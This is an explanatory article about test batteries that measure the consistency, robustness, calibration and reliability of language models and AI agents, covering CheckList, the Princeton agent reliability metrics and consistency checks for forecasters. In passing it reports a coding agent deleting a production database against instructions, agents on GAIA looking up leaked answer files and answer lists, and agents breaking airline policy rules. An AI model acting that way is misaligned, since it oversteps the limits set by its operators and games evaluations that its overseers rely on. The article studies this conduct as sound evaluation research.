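# Diagnostic test batteries for AI models: checking consistency, stability and failure patterns

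## What a health check of a model tests

A diagnostic test battery for an AI model is a fixed set of tests that are run together to produce a profile of the model. The idea comes from medical examinations and engineering inspections. Researchers use these batteries to check whether a model gives consistent answers, whether it stays stable when someone makes a harmless change to its input, whether its errors follow a recognisable pattern, and whether the model behind a given name has changed since they last tested it. Most proposals date from 2025 and 2026 and concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

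The results for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, show why a single accuracy score is not enough. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it about 970 problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark of school mathematics, and it solved 94.0% of them. They had a second model reword each problem, about eight times on average, and discarded rewrites that failed automatic checks for equal meaning. They also turned off the randomness in GPT-4.1's answers so that only the wording could make a difference. Average accuracy across all the wordings was 89.7%, but GPT-4.1 answered every wording correctly for only 70.0% of the problems. It failed at least one rewording of about a quarter of the problems it had solved as originally written.

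An accuracy score misses this because it counts right answers without tracking which questions they belong to, so losses and gains cancel. For example, Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. It got the same score in the original wording and by majority answer across the wordings. That is 65 right answers out of 385 both times, but 22 of the original 65 were no longer right and 22 others had become right. Another 45 or so questions moved between a wrong answer and no answer, which does not change accuracy.

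Part of GPT-4.1's drop comes from flaws in the test. Human annotators who compared the rewrites with the originals disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, and one bad rewrite can be enough to remove a problem from the 70%.

GPT-4.1 is also an old model by now, and newer ones do better, though unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam*, by a Google team (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 recent models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and each model tried each task six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four of them drawn at random are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that gets five of the six right has 83% accuracy on that task, but the chance of four right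 answers is only 5/15, or one third. Multiplying the chances for the four tasks in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. On that measure GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4%, compared with 97.8% for single tries, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, compared with 93.4%.

The variants within a family can have different right answers, so a failure on one variant is not the same as a changed answer to a single question. The rates also do not carry over to ordinary use, because the team kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed. Some models give very stable answers on some subjects. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), both models kept the same central meaning across 30 repeats of each prompt and five rewordings of questions about H5N1 bird flu. Researchers therefore have to measure stability separately for each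 model and task.

### The basic terms

*Consistency* is agreement among a model's own outputs, correct or not, across repeated runs or logically related questions. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), for example, models received ten identical requests to predict how a person would answer a survey item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost the same reply each time (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), while GPT-5.4-mini's replies varied much more (0.60).

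*Robustness* is how well a model's performance holds up under a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to its input, surroundings or internal parts. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a model that was 78.7% accurate on chest X-rays but whose predictions flipped in 74% of cases when the input was reworded.

The usual measure here is the flip rate, the share of answers that change under a perturbation, and it means little without its denominator. *PSF-Med* (2026) defines it as the share of questions for which at least one rewording changes the answer, a number that tends to rise with every rewording a tester adds. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the share of rewordings that change the answer to each question, then averages those shares across questions.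 It also reports the share of questions on which at least one rewording turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. For the open model Llama 3.1 8B, on the same set of diagnostic questions, the average share of rewordings was 7% and the share of questions was 20%.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Alkaeed and colleagues measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. Mistral 7B's confidence averaged 0.91 on a set of medical exam questions, but it got 38% of them right.

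*Drift* is a change in a deployed model's behaviour over time, whether or not the provider announces it. During Kelly and colleagues' study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so anyone still requesting the old model by name would have been testing a different one.

A *failure signature* is a recurring pattern of errors that points to a particular weakness or cause. Kelly and colleagues describe one in which a model gives the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though its key condition has been changed. Errors of this kind, in which the model answers the familiar version of a question and overlooks the changed detail, made up 8% of the wrong answers in their study.

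### Health checks and fairness audits

Unlike a health check, a bias or ethics audit tests whether a model treats people fairly and acceptably, so the auditor needs a standard of fair treatment. A tester who rewords a maths problem only needs to know that the two versions mean the same thing.

Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* that fairness has had most of the attention in medicine and that robustness matters equally. They looked at about 50 biomedical models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. For another third, the evidence was steady performance across several datasets. They consider this a convenient proxy but not a guarantee of robustness, because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

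The two kinds of examination can nevertheless share a procedure. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) includes the case of a 66-year-old man who becomes short of breath during the night, one day after a hip replacement. The instructions are to change the patient to a woman, adjust the pronouns, and leave every other medical detail unchanged. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) includes such swaps alongside versions in which the patient merely sounds more hesitant or more colourful. The sex swap has the same form as any other perturbation test, but the reason for running it makes it a fairness test.

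The difference in purpose also changes how to interpret the results. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency cases on a five-level scale, then swapped the patient's sex and first name in 9,346 of them. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the ratings changed, depending on the model. Nemotron-3-Super had the highest rate, but its changes went almost equally in both directions. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the female version received the less urgent rating about 2.15 times as often as the male version. Nemotron does worst in a health check, where any change is a fault. A fairness auditor would worry more about DeepSeek, because its changes mostly put women at a disadvantage.

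Deciding that an answer should not change takes more judgement here than with a reworded arithmetic problem, because sex is sometimes medically relevant. Young and Matthews therefore left out obstetric cases and excluded a further 22 sex-linked cases from the comparison.

Audits can also become repeatable tests. Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Evaluation Authorities* that their own audits took several months per system and that auditors typically do the work once and discard it. They took one narrow aspect of bias, whether software recognises personal names common in different languages equally well, and turned it into an automatic robustness test that uses secret data and can be run on any similar product.

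### CheckList and the borrowed traditions

Researchers were testing the behaviour of language software before such tests were described in medical terms. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool in which testers fill in a grid. The rows are capabilities, including fairness and the ability to handle negation, names or typing errors, and the columns are three types of test. Tests of Google's commercial sentiment analysis service, which rates a text as positive, negative or neutral, provide an example of each type.

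A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases with known answers. The team used a template to generate sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which should be classified as negative. The service failed on 76.4% of them.

In an *invariance test*, the tester changes part of the input that should not affect the model's prediction. In one such test, swapping one place name for another in tweets to airlines, such as Cuba for Canada, changed the predicted sentiment in 20.8% of cases.

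In a *directional expectation test*, the tester makes a change that should affect the model's output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its sentiment score more positive. When testers added negative phrases like this one, the score rose noticeably in 34.6% of cases.

The second and third types are useful for tasks without an answer key, because the tester only compares two outputs of the same model.

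Ribeiro and colleagues queried the commercial services in November 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so these failure rates don't describe current systems. Their evidence for the method is less dated. Eighteen people with experience in the field spent two hours testing a model. Those who worked without guidance found 2.2 bugs worth fixing on average, and those who had CheckList's list of capabilities and its templates found 6.2. The groups were small and the participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, although a new rater later reached nearly the same totals. Ribeiro and colleagues also warned against reading too much into a pass. The commercial services passed simple fairness checks, but in the researchers' view this showed only that the systems were not unfair enough to fail them.

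CheckList took its three test types from software testing. The first follows the unit test, which checks one small behaviour against a known result. The other two follow the metamorphic test, which checks whether two outputs relate to each other as expected, so the programmer doesn't need to know the right output for either.

Later proposals also draw on safety engineering. A group at Princeton has used its standards for a reliability profile of AI agents, which are language models that use tools over several steps to complete a task. In safety engineering, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) explains, a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. Engineers then ask how each part of the system could fail, what would cause the failure, how anyone would notice it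 and what would limit the damage. This procedure is called failure modes and effects analysis. The paper adds that the evidence is no longer valid once the model, its data sources or its tools change.

Psychological measurement contributes two questions, whether a second sitting gives the same score and whether a test measures the trait it is named after. Psychologists ask them because they treat a score as a sign of a trait that nobody can observe directly. Medicine contributes the most ambitious idea, that an examination can end in a diagnosis.

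### What the medical comparison needs

A battery needs a baseline, the reference behaviour against which a tester judges a result abnormal, just as doctors need to know the temperature of healthy people to recognise 39°C as a fever. Young and Matthews used two baselines. They measured the first by giving one model unchanged cases a second time, and found that 0.4% of the ratings moved by chance. The second was a convention that a flip rate above 5% would count as a problem. They set this threshold in advance, which stopped them from choosing it after seeing the data.

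Kelly and colleagues compared their models with people, who solved 90.8% of the original tasks in the final set with one attempt each. But nobody asked people to answer all four variants four times, so we don't know whether 73.7% on that measure is poor by human standards.

Medicine also has known conditions that explain the signs it finds. Fever, for example, can be a sign of malaria, which a laboratory can confirm by finding the parasite in the blood. When a model fails a counting task, one possible diagnosis is that it cannot count. Kelly and colleagues tested diagnoses of this kind by checking whether failures clustered within families of similar tasks, as they should if an ability is missing. They clustered only slightly. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 80.5% of families, compared with the 77.4% expected if failures on the four variants were unrelated. Most failures therefore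 have some cause other than a missing ability, and that cause is not yet known.

The team also had an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, assign a cause to each failure. A second judge chose the same cause 84% of the time. This makes the labels repeatable, but two judges can agree on the wrong cause, and humans only spot-checked the labels.

Finally, doctors know how often their tests err. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. The 7.6% disagreement over GSM8K rewrites shows how much specificity can matter. With eight rewrites per problem, and if bad rewrites fell at random, nearly half of the problems would have at least one bad rewrite. Many of those would not change the answer, and when Faghih and colleagues made a second judge approve every rewrite, disagreement fell to about 2.3%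 and the general pattern held. They call their figures a lower bound on instability, since real users vary their wording far more. The limited variety does lower the figures, but bad rewrites raise them, and the 70.0% mixes the two effects in unknown proportion.

Sensitivity is harder to establish because it requires models with known faults. The direct way to get them is to plant a defect, called a seeded fault, and see whether the test finds it. Faghih and colleagues and Kelly and colleagues both tested models as the developers supplied them, without seeded faults, so the share of faulty models that either test would catch is unknown.

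## The Princeton reliability profile for AI agents

An agent's mistakes can be hard to undo. In 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database against its instructions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that the usual measure of an agent, the share of tasks it completes, gives little warning of such failures, because a badly formatted answer and a deleted file both count simply as failures. They propose twelve other metrics, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

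### Standards from safety engineering

The four dimensions come from a survey of standards in aviation, nuclear power, car manufacturing and other industries where failures can kill. For consistency, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. For robustness, it also requires tests of aircraft sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, because performance should decline gradually when conditions get worse.

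Predictability concerns whether people can tell in advance how and when a system will fail. Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible reactor failures. Nobody can yet do this for an agent, so the Princeton group asks the narrower question of whether an agent can detect when it has probably failed. Safety means limiting how severe a failure can be. Aviation rules allow minor faults to occur far more often than catastrophic ones, for which the target is one per billion flight hours.

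Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that no agent can meet this definition today. People disagree about whether a correct result reached unsafely is a failure, users can ask an agent for almost anything, and the websites and software around it keep changing. They therefore offer their metrics as a working substitute. They point out that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had formal models of reliability.

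The Princeton scores are averages over test tasks, with no unit of exposure. Pan and colleagues, who are reliability engineers, want failures counted per mile, per task-hour or per tool call, because a count without a denominator is not a rate. Without such a unit, nobody can compare the scores with the aviation target. The tests are also far too small for that comparison. An agent that breaks no rule in 100 independent runs could still have a true violation rate of 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

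### Outcome consistency

The central metric is outcome consistency, which measures whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If p is the share of runs that succeed, the score for the task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The task score equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), to its largest possible value, 0.25.

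An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1. Four successes give p = 0.8 and a score of 0.36, and three give a score of 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. This is deliberate, since an operator can avoid giving an agent tasks that it always fails, but it makes the score hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest model in the study, solved 12.9% of the tasks in one benchmark and scored 0.84 for outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the most accurate agent solved 79.2% and also scored 0.84.

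This metric is only partly independent of accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of it. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy A must score at least (2A − 1)². That minimum is 0.55 for Claude 3 Haiku, however erratic it is, and 0 for an agent with 50% accuracy.

The number of runs also affects the consistency score. Suppose an agent succeeds or fails on every task by the toss of a fair coin, so its true consistency is 0. Of the 32 possible sequences of five tosses, 2 are unanimous, 10 split four to one and 20 split three to two. The average score is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2. In general, a coin-flipping agent averages 1/K over K runs, because a few tosses often agree by luck.

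Neither the paper nor its appendix corrects for this. The Princeton group explains on its online dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, that it wants to describe the runs it observed, not estimate what would happen over many more. That is legitimate, but users of an agent care about future runs. With five runs, the correction is to subtract 0.2 and divide by 0.8, so a published score of 0.60 becomes 0.50. The agents' ranking would stay the same as long as all had the same number of runs.

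This formula corrects an earlier version, which gave zero to every task whose runs did not all agree, until four outside readers noticed the mistake. The older scores are therefore the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. In the March 2026 version of Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, that share ranged from 31% to 77% across 13 agents.

### The other metrics

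Two more consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes in different runs. Suppose an agent searches for a flight, opens the customer's record and makes a booking in one run, but opens the record before searching in the next. The first metric compares how often each type of action occurs, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Both runs contain the same actions, so the score is a perfect 1. The second metric counts the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence and subtracts the result from 1. Here, two edits in a sequence of three actions give a score of 1 − 2/3, or 0.33.

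Resource consistency measures how similar the agent's use of money, time and computing is from run to run. The score is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the kinds of resource. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is 0.61.

Each of the three robustness metrics is the agent's accuracy under a perturbation divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. The perturbations are tool faults, changes in the format of data and tools, and reworded instructions. Because the formula compares two averages, gains on some items can cancel losses on others, as happened for Qwen-3 on TruthfulQA.

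For predictability, testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. They compute three numbers from the replies:

- Calibration groups the tasks by stated confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. The score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups.
- Discrimination takes every pair of one successful and one failed task, and counts how often the agent was more confident about the success. Guessing gives 0.5.
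- The Brier score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A failure at 90% confidence costs 0.81, and a success at the same confidence costs 0.01.

An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't use its confidence to decide which results to check. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures, so it is the only predictability measure used in the overall score.

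The safety score combines two metrics, compliance and harm. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as verifying a customer's identity. The harm score is 1 minus the average severity of the violations, each rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity. On the airline tasks, Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page lists a compliance of 0.359 and a harm score of 0.300, so the safety score is 1 − 0.641 × 0.700 = 0.551.

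The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look excellent. They advise treating any fall in safety as a reason to stop, whatever the other scores are. But the safety score is also an average, so the agent in their example would get 0.99 even if the catastrophe had the highest severity. A cautious operator would therefore need to read the list of violations.

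### The experiment

The researchers used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and a program compares the short final answer with a key. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings, and succeeds if the database ends in the right state. The group used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

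The protocol calls for five runs of each task. The group set the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero where it could. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, lack that setting, so the group ran them with their defaults. Even at zero temperature, small rounding differences on the provider's hardware can change an answer. The tests may also add some variation, since web pages change and the simulated customer is a language model too.

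GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reworded each task five times as a hurried user might write it, with typing errors, abbreviations and missing capitals. The Princeton group also renamed data fields, changed date and time formats, and used a program to inject faults such as timeouts into 20% of tool calls. GPT-4o also judged safety violations.

### What the scores show

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that about two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In Princeton's table, which averages the two benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The contrast is real but depends partly on the scale. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was already near its ceiling for most agents. The gap between overall reliability and a perfect score fell by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

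The parts of the reliability profile changed unevenly between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The GAIA scores below come from the same page as before, and the τ-bench scores come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

| | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33.2% | 62.8% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
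| Overall reliability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

On GAIA, accuracy almost doubled while outcome consistency barely changed. Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they used than in the order they used them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 on GAIA for using the same types of action and 0.53 for using them in the same sequence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways. Costs became less predictable on harder questions, where the Claude and Gemini models took many more steps.

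The τ-bench consistency scores rest on only 26 tasks, and they fit three runs per task rather than the five in the protocol. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5%, for example, matches 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs rounds to that figure. With three runs, its consistency score of 0.829 means it had the same outcome every time on 21 tasks. GPT-5.2 did so on 20 and Claude 3 Haiku on 19. GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku therefore differ by only two tasks on consistency, although their accuracies are 79.5% and 20.5%. A coin-flipping agent would have an average consistency score of 0.33.

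Calibration improved more clearly, and the Claude models did best. Some of that improvement follows from higher accuracy alone, because an overconfident agent becomes better calibrated when it succeeds more often. A fairer baseline is an agent that always reports its average success rate, A, which would get a Brier score of 1 − A(1 − A). On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, below its baseline of 0.76. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 against a baseline of 0.837, so the newer model's self-assessment did improve, but it was only slightly better than reporting the average every time.

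Discrimination rose on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where some newer models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on GAIA had a discrimination score of only 0.57, close to guessing, so its stated confidence would give users almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

The robustness results surprised the researchers. Agents handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under faults, while six lost more than a fifth under rewording. Those six included the agent with the highest overall reliability on that benchmark, whose accuracy fell by 23%.

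The two tests differ in strength, which explains part of this contrast. In the published pseudocode, the program injects faults into 20% of calls but also retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore meets a fault in only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%, of calls. In a task with 20 calls, it has roughly a one-in-three chance of meeting any fault. The result shows that agents tolerate occasional faults, but not how they would behave if a fifth of their calls failed.

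The rewordings also have weaknesses. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewrites that failed a check for equal meaning, but the Princeton protocol describes only removing formatting debris and very short texts. In one of its examples, a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands is reworded as a question about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Errors like this raise the robustness score, while rewordings that lose a detail lower it.

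Safety improved markedly. On τ-bench, Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. The remaining violations were only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.60 compared with 0.70. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models. The severity scale is lenient on the exposure of personal data. The judge is told to rate it as high, at 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula counts nearly all of that range as medium.

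### Errors in the answer key

The faulty half of τ-bench shows how a bad test can make a model look unreliable. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel flights in violation of the airline's policy, or gave past dates that made the request impossible. An agent that followed the policy and was rightly confident was scored as both wrong and overconfident.

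An older version of the tracker has results with and without these tasks for GPT-5.2 at a setting labelled xhigh. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page gives an accuracy of 51.6% and a calibration score of 0.676 on all 50 tasks, compared with 67.7% and 0.810 on the 26 verified tasks. Removing the other 24 tasks shrank the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 percentage points for the same model. The accuracy figures imply that the model passed only 34% of runs on the removed tasks, some of which had keys that would accept no correct solution. The removed tasks may also have been harder.

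Most agents showed the same improvement in predictability and safety. Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably. This makes sense because an agent fails an impossible task every time, and its score rises under the formula as a result.

GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could find the answers. The folder open to the agent held a file with the correct answer. File names also revealed which benchmark the agent was taking, and many agents went straight to websites that host the answer list. The researchers closed these routes before the final experiments. They also added a missing software component whose absence had made every agent fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would otherwise have counted as perfect consistency.

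### Is reliability separate from capability?

Rabanser and colleagues answer two objections in an appendix. The first is that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so reliability doesn't need to be measured separately. They concede that a model with 100% accuracy is consistent, because it always succeeds, and can be perfectly calibrated by always claiming certainty. By the same argument, a perfect classifier would be perfectly fair. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can behave very differently. If an agent always fails the same tasks, its developers can find the cause or avoid giving it those tasks, which they cannot do if the tasks it fails change from run to run.

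The concession could have been narrower, because robustness and safety would need separate tests even for an agent with a perfect benchmark score. Perfect accuracy on a fixed set of questions doesn't show whether the agent would answer them correctly if they were reworded, and an agent can reach the right database state after skipping an identity check.

The scores only partly support the reply. Across the 15 agents in Princeton's table, accuracy and overall reliability correlate at 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, so an agent's overall reliability can be predicted fairly well from its accuracy. Most of the link comes from predictability, which correlates with accuracy at 0.93. This is partly built into the formula, because an agent that always claims certainty gets a Brier score equal to its accuracy. Accuracy correlates less strongly with consistency (0.54) and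 robustness (0.31).

Those two dimensions, and the individual metrics under them, add the most information beyond an accuracy score. Two agents with almost the same average accuracy, 49.9% and 50.3%, scored 0.67 and 0.55 for outcome consistency. The more consistent agent handled rewordings worse, scoring 0.87 compared with 0.96. A buyer choosing between them would learn more from these separate scores than from accuracy or from their overall reliability scores of 0.77 and 0.80.

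The second objection is that consistency is not always desirable. People who use an agent for brainstorming want different ideas each time, and an agent that tries several routes may cope better with obstacles than one that always follows the same plan. Rabanser and colleagues agree, but say users can reweight the metrics or leave out those that do not suit their purpose. They would also require more reliability from an agent that works unsupervised. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be useful because a programmer reviews its work, but the same failure rate may be too high for an agent that issues refunds on its own.

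But if every user chooses different weights, there is no longer a single reliability score for comparing agents, and a developer can pick the weights that favour its own product. Outcome consistency is the hardest part of reliability to give up, because even in creative work, a user who asks for ten different ideas wants ten usable ones every time.

### Two benchmarks and no new models

The profile is based only on web research questions and airline customer service. The results on these two tasks already differ on discrimination and on the size of the gains in reliability, so a third kind of task could give different results again. The researchers also used only one scaffold for each benchmark. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it. A different one might retry failed calls or check the agent's work, which would change the model's profile.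 The researchers plan to test widely used coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

They also argue that their metrics could have given warning of real failures, including the Replit database deletion. For that case they point to the harm metric and to tests of whether an agent still obeys an instruction not to delete anything when it is reworded. But they matched metrics to incidents afterwards and did not run the tests on the systems involved, so the argument is plausible but untested.

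On 25 November 2026 the tracker still listed the same 15 agents, none newer than Gemini 3.5 Flash from May. It had no scores for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Kelly and colleagues tested on their simple tasks.

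## Consistency checks when there is no answer key

The Princeton tests compare each result with an answer key, and errors in the key distorted some of the scores. Other questions have no answer key. Nobody can look up who will win an election in 2028, and no human plays chess well enough to grade the moves of a program that beats every grandmaster. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed finding errors in such cases by asking a model several related questions and looking for answers that cannot all be right.

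In one of their examples, a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. It should then give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, because a team cannot win the cup otherwise. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the check doesn't show which.

Each check needs two relations: one between the questions, which a person can verify, and one that the true answers must then satisfy. CheckList's invariance tests are the simplest case, because the true answers must be equal. Correct answers never contradict each other, so a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. A model can still pass the check with wrong answers if they are consistent with each other.

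### Chess, forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues first tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. They generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations or reflections to each and recorded the largest difference in rating. The difference exceeded 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions and 0.5 for 0.09%, or about 180 positions.

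Another check is to play the move Leela recommends and compare its ratings of the position before and after. In one position from a master-level game, Leela's estimate of Black's chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the recommended move. The move was a blunder that gave White a chance to checkmate.

The number of contradictions found also depends on how the tester searches for them. With a stronger setting of Leela, 0.01% of random positions produced differences above 0.75. An algorithm that evolved positions to maximize the difference raised the rate to between 0.08% and 0.2% over three runs. A low failure rate on random inputs is therefore weak evidence about the worst cases.

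The team asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to forecast future events. The probabilities of an event and its negation should add up to 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed that total by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of 175 pairs, and GPT-4 did so in 10.9%. GPT-4's forecasts for reworded versions of the same question differed by more than 0.2 for 12.5% of questions. Random variation between runs explained less than a fifth of such failures.

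GPT-4 improved much less on Bayes' rule, which requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equals P(B given A) × P(A). It failed 58.8% of these checks, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fluri and colleagues take this as a sign that complex checks may keep finding errors as models improve. But the team also scored this check more strictly, using the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of only 0.04 counted as a strong violation.

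In one of the legal tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo made bail decisions for 1,560 suspects based on their criminal records. The team altered each record in ten ways, for example by changing the arrest from a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. A tester can identify these decisions as inconsistent without judging who deserves bail, because a worse record should not help a suspect.

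A smaller model predicted whether cases before the European Court of Human Rights involved a violation. Its predictions barely changed when the team reworded a random fact. When they reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7% of its "violation" predictions.

These are results for the models of 2023. Later researchers repeated the forecasting checks on newer ones, with a better way of scoring contradictions.

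### Betting against a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its negation 0.55. These probabilities imply that $0.60 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.55 is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells the forecaster both bets collects $1.15. Exactly one bet pays out, so the seller keeps $0.15 whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the same person could make a sure profit by buying both bets from the forecaster.

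A Dutch book is a set of bets with a guaranteed profit. As Andrews and Sarkar explain in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a Dutch book exists exactly when no single probability distribution fits all of the forecasts. The size of the guaranteed profit can therefore measure how inconsistent the forecasts are, even before the outcome is known.

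Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a score on this idea in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They didn't use the plain 15 cents, because it ignores how extreme the forecasts are. Forecasts of 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite add up to 1.10, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.90, so both pairs miss 1 by 0.10. The second pair is a worse contradiction because it puts the chance that the event doesn't happen at 11% in one answer and 1% in the other.

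Their score comes from a market in which prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns ln(p′) − ln(p) if the event happens, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The inconsistency score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event with probability p and a negation with probability q, it is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For the pair 0.60 and 0.55, the two square roots are 0.520 and 0.469, and the score is 0.023. The trader earns this amount by moving the prices to about 0.526 and 0.474, which add up to 1. The score is 0.010 for the pair 0.50 and 0.60, and 0.057 for 0.89 and 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the score is 0.01 or higher, so that small fluctuations don't count as failures.

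They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on ten kinds of check. Some questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model generated the others from news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the platform questions and 52% of the news questions. These figures are not comparable with GPT-4's 10.9%, because the earlier threshold for failure was about twice as lenient.

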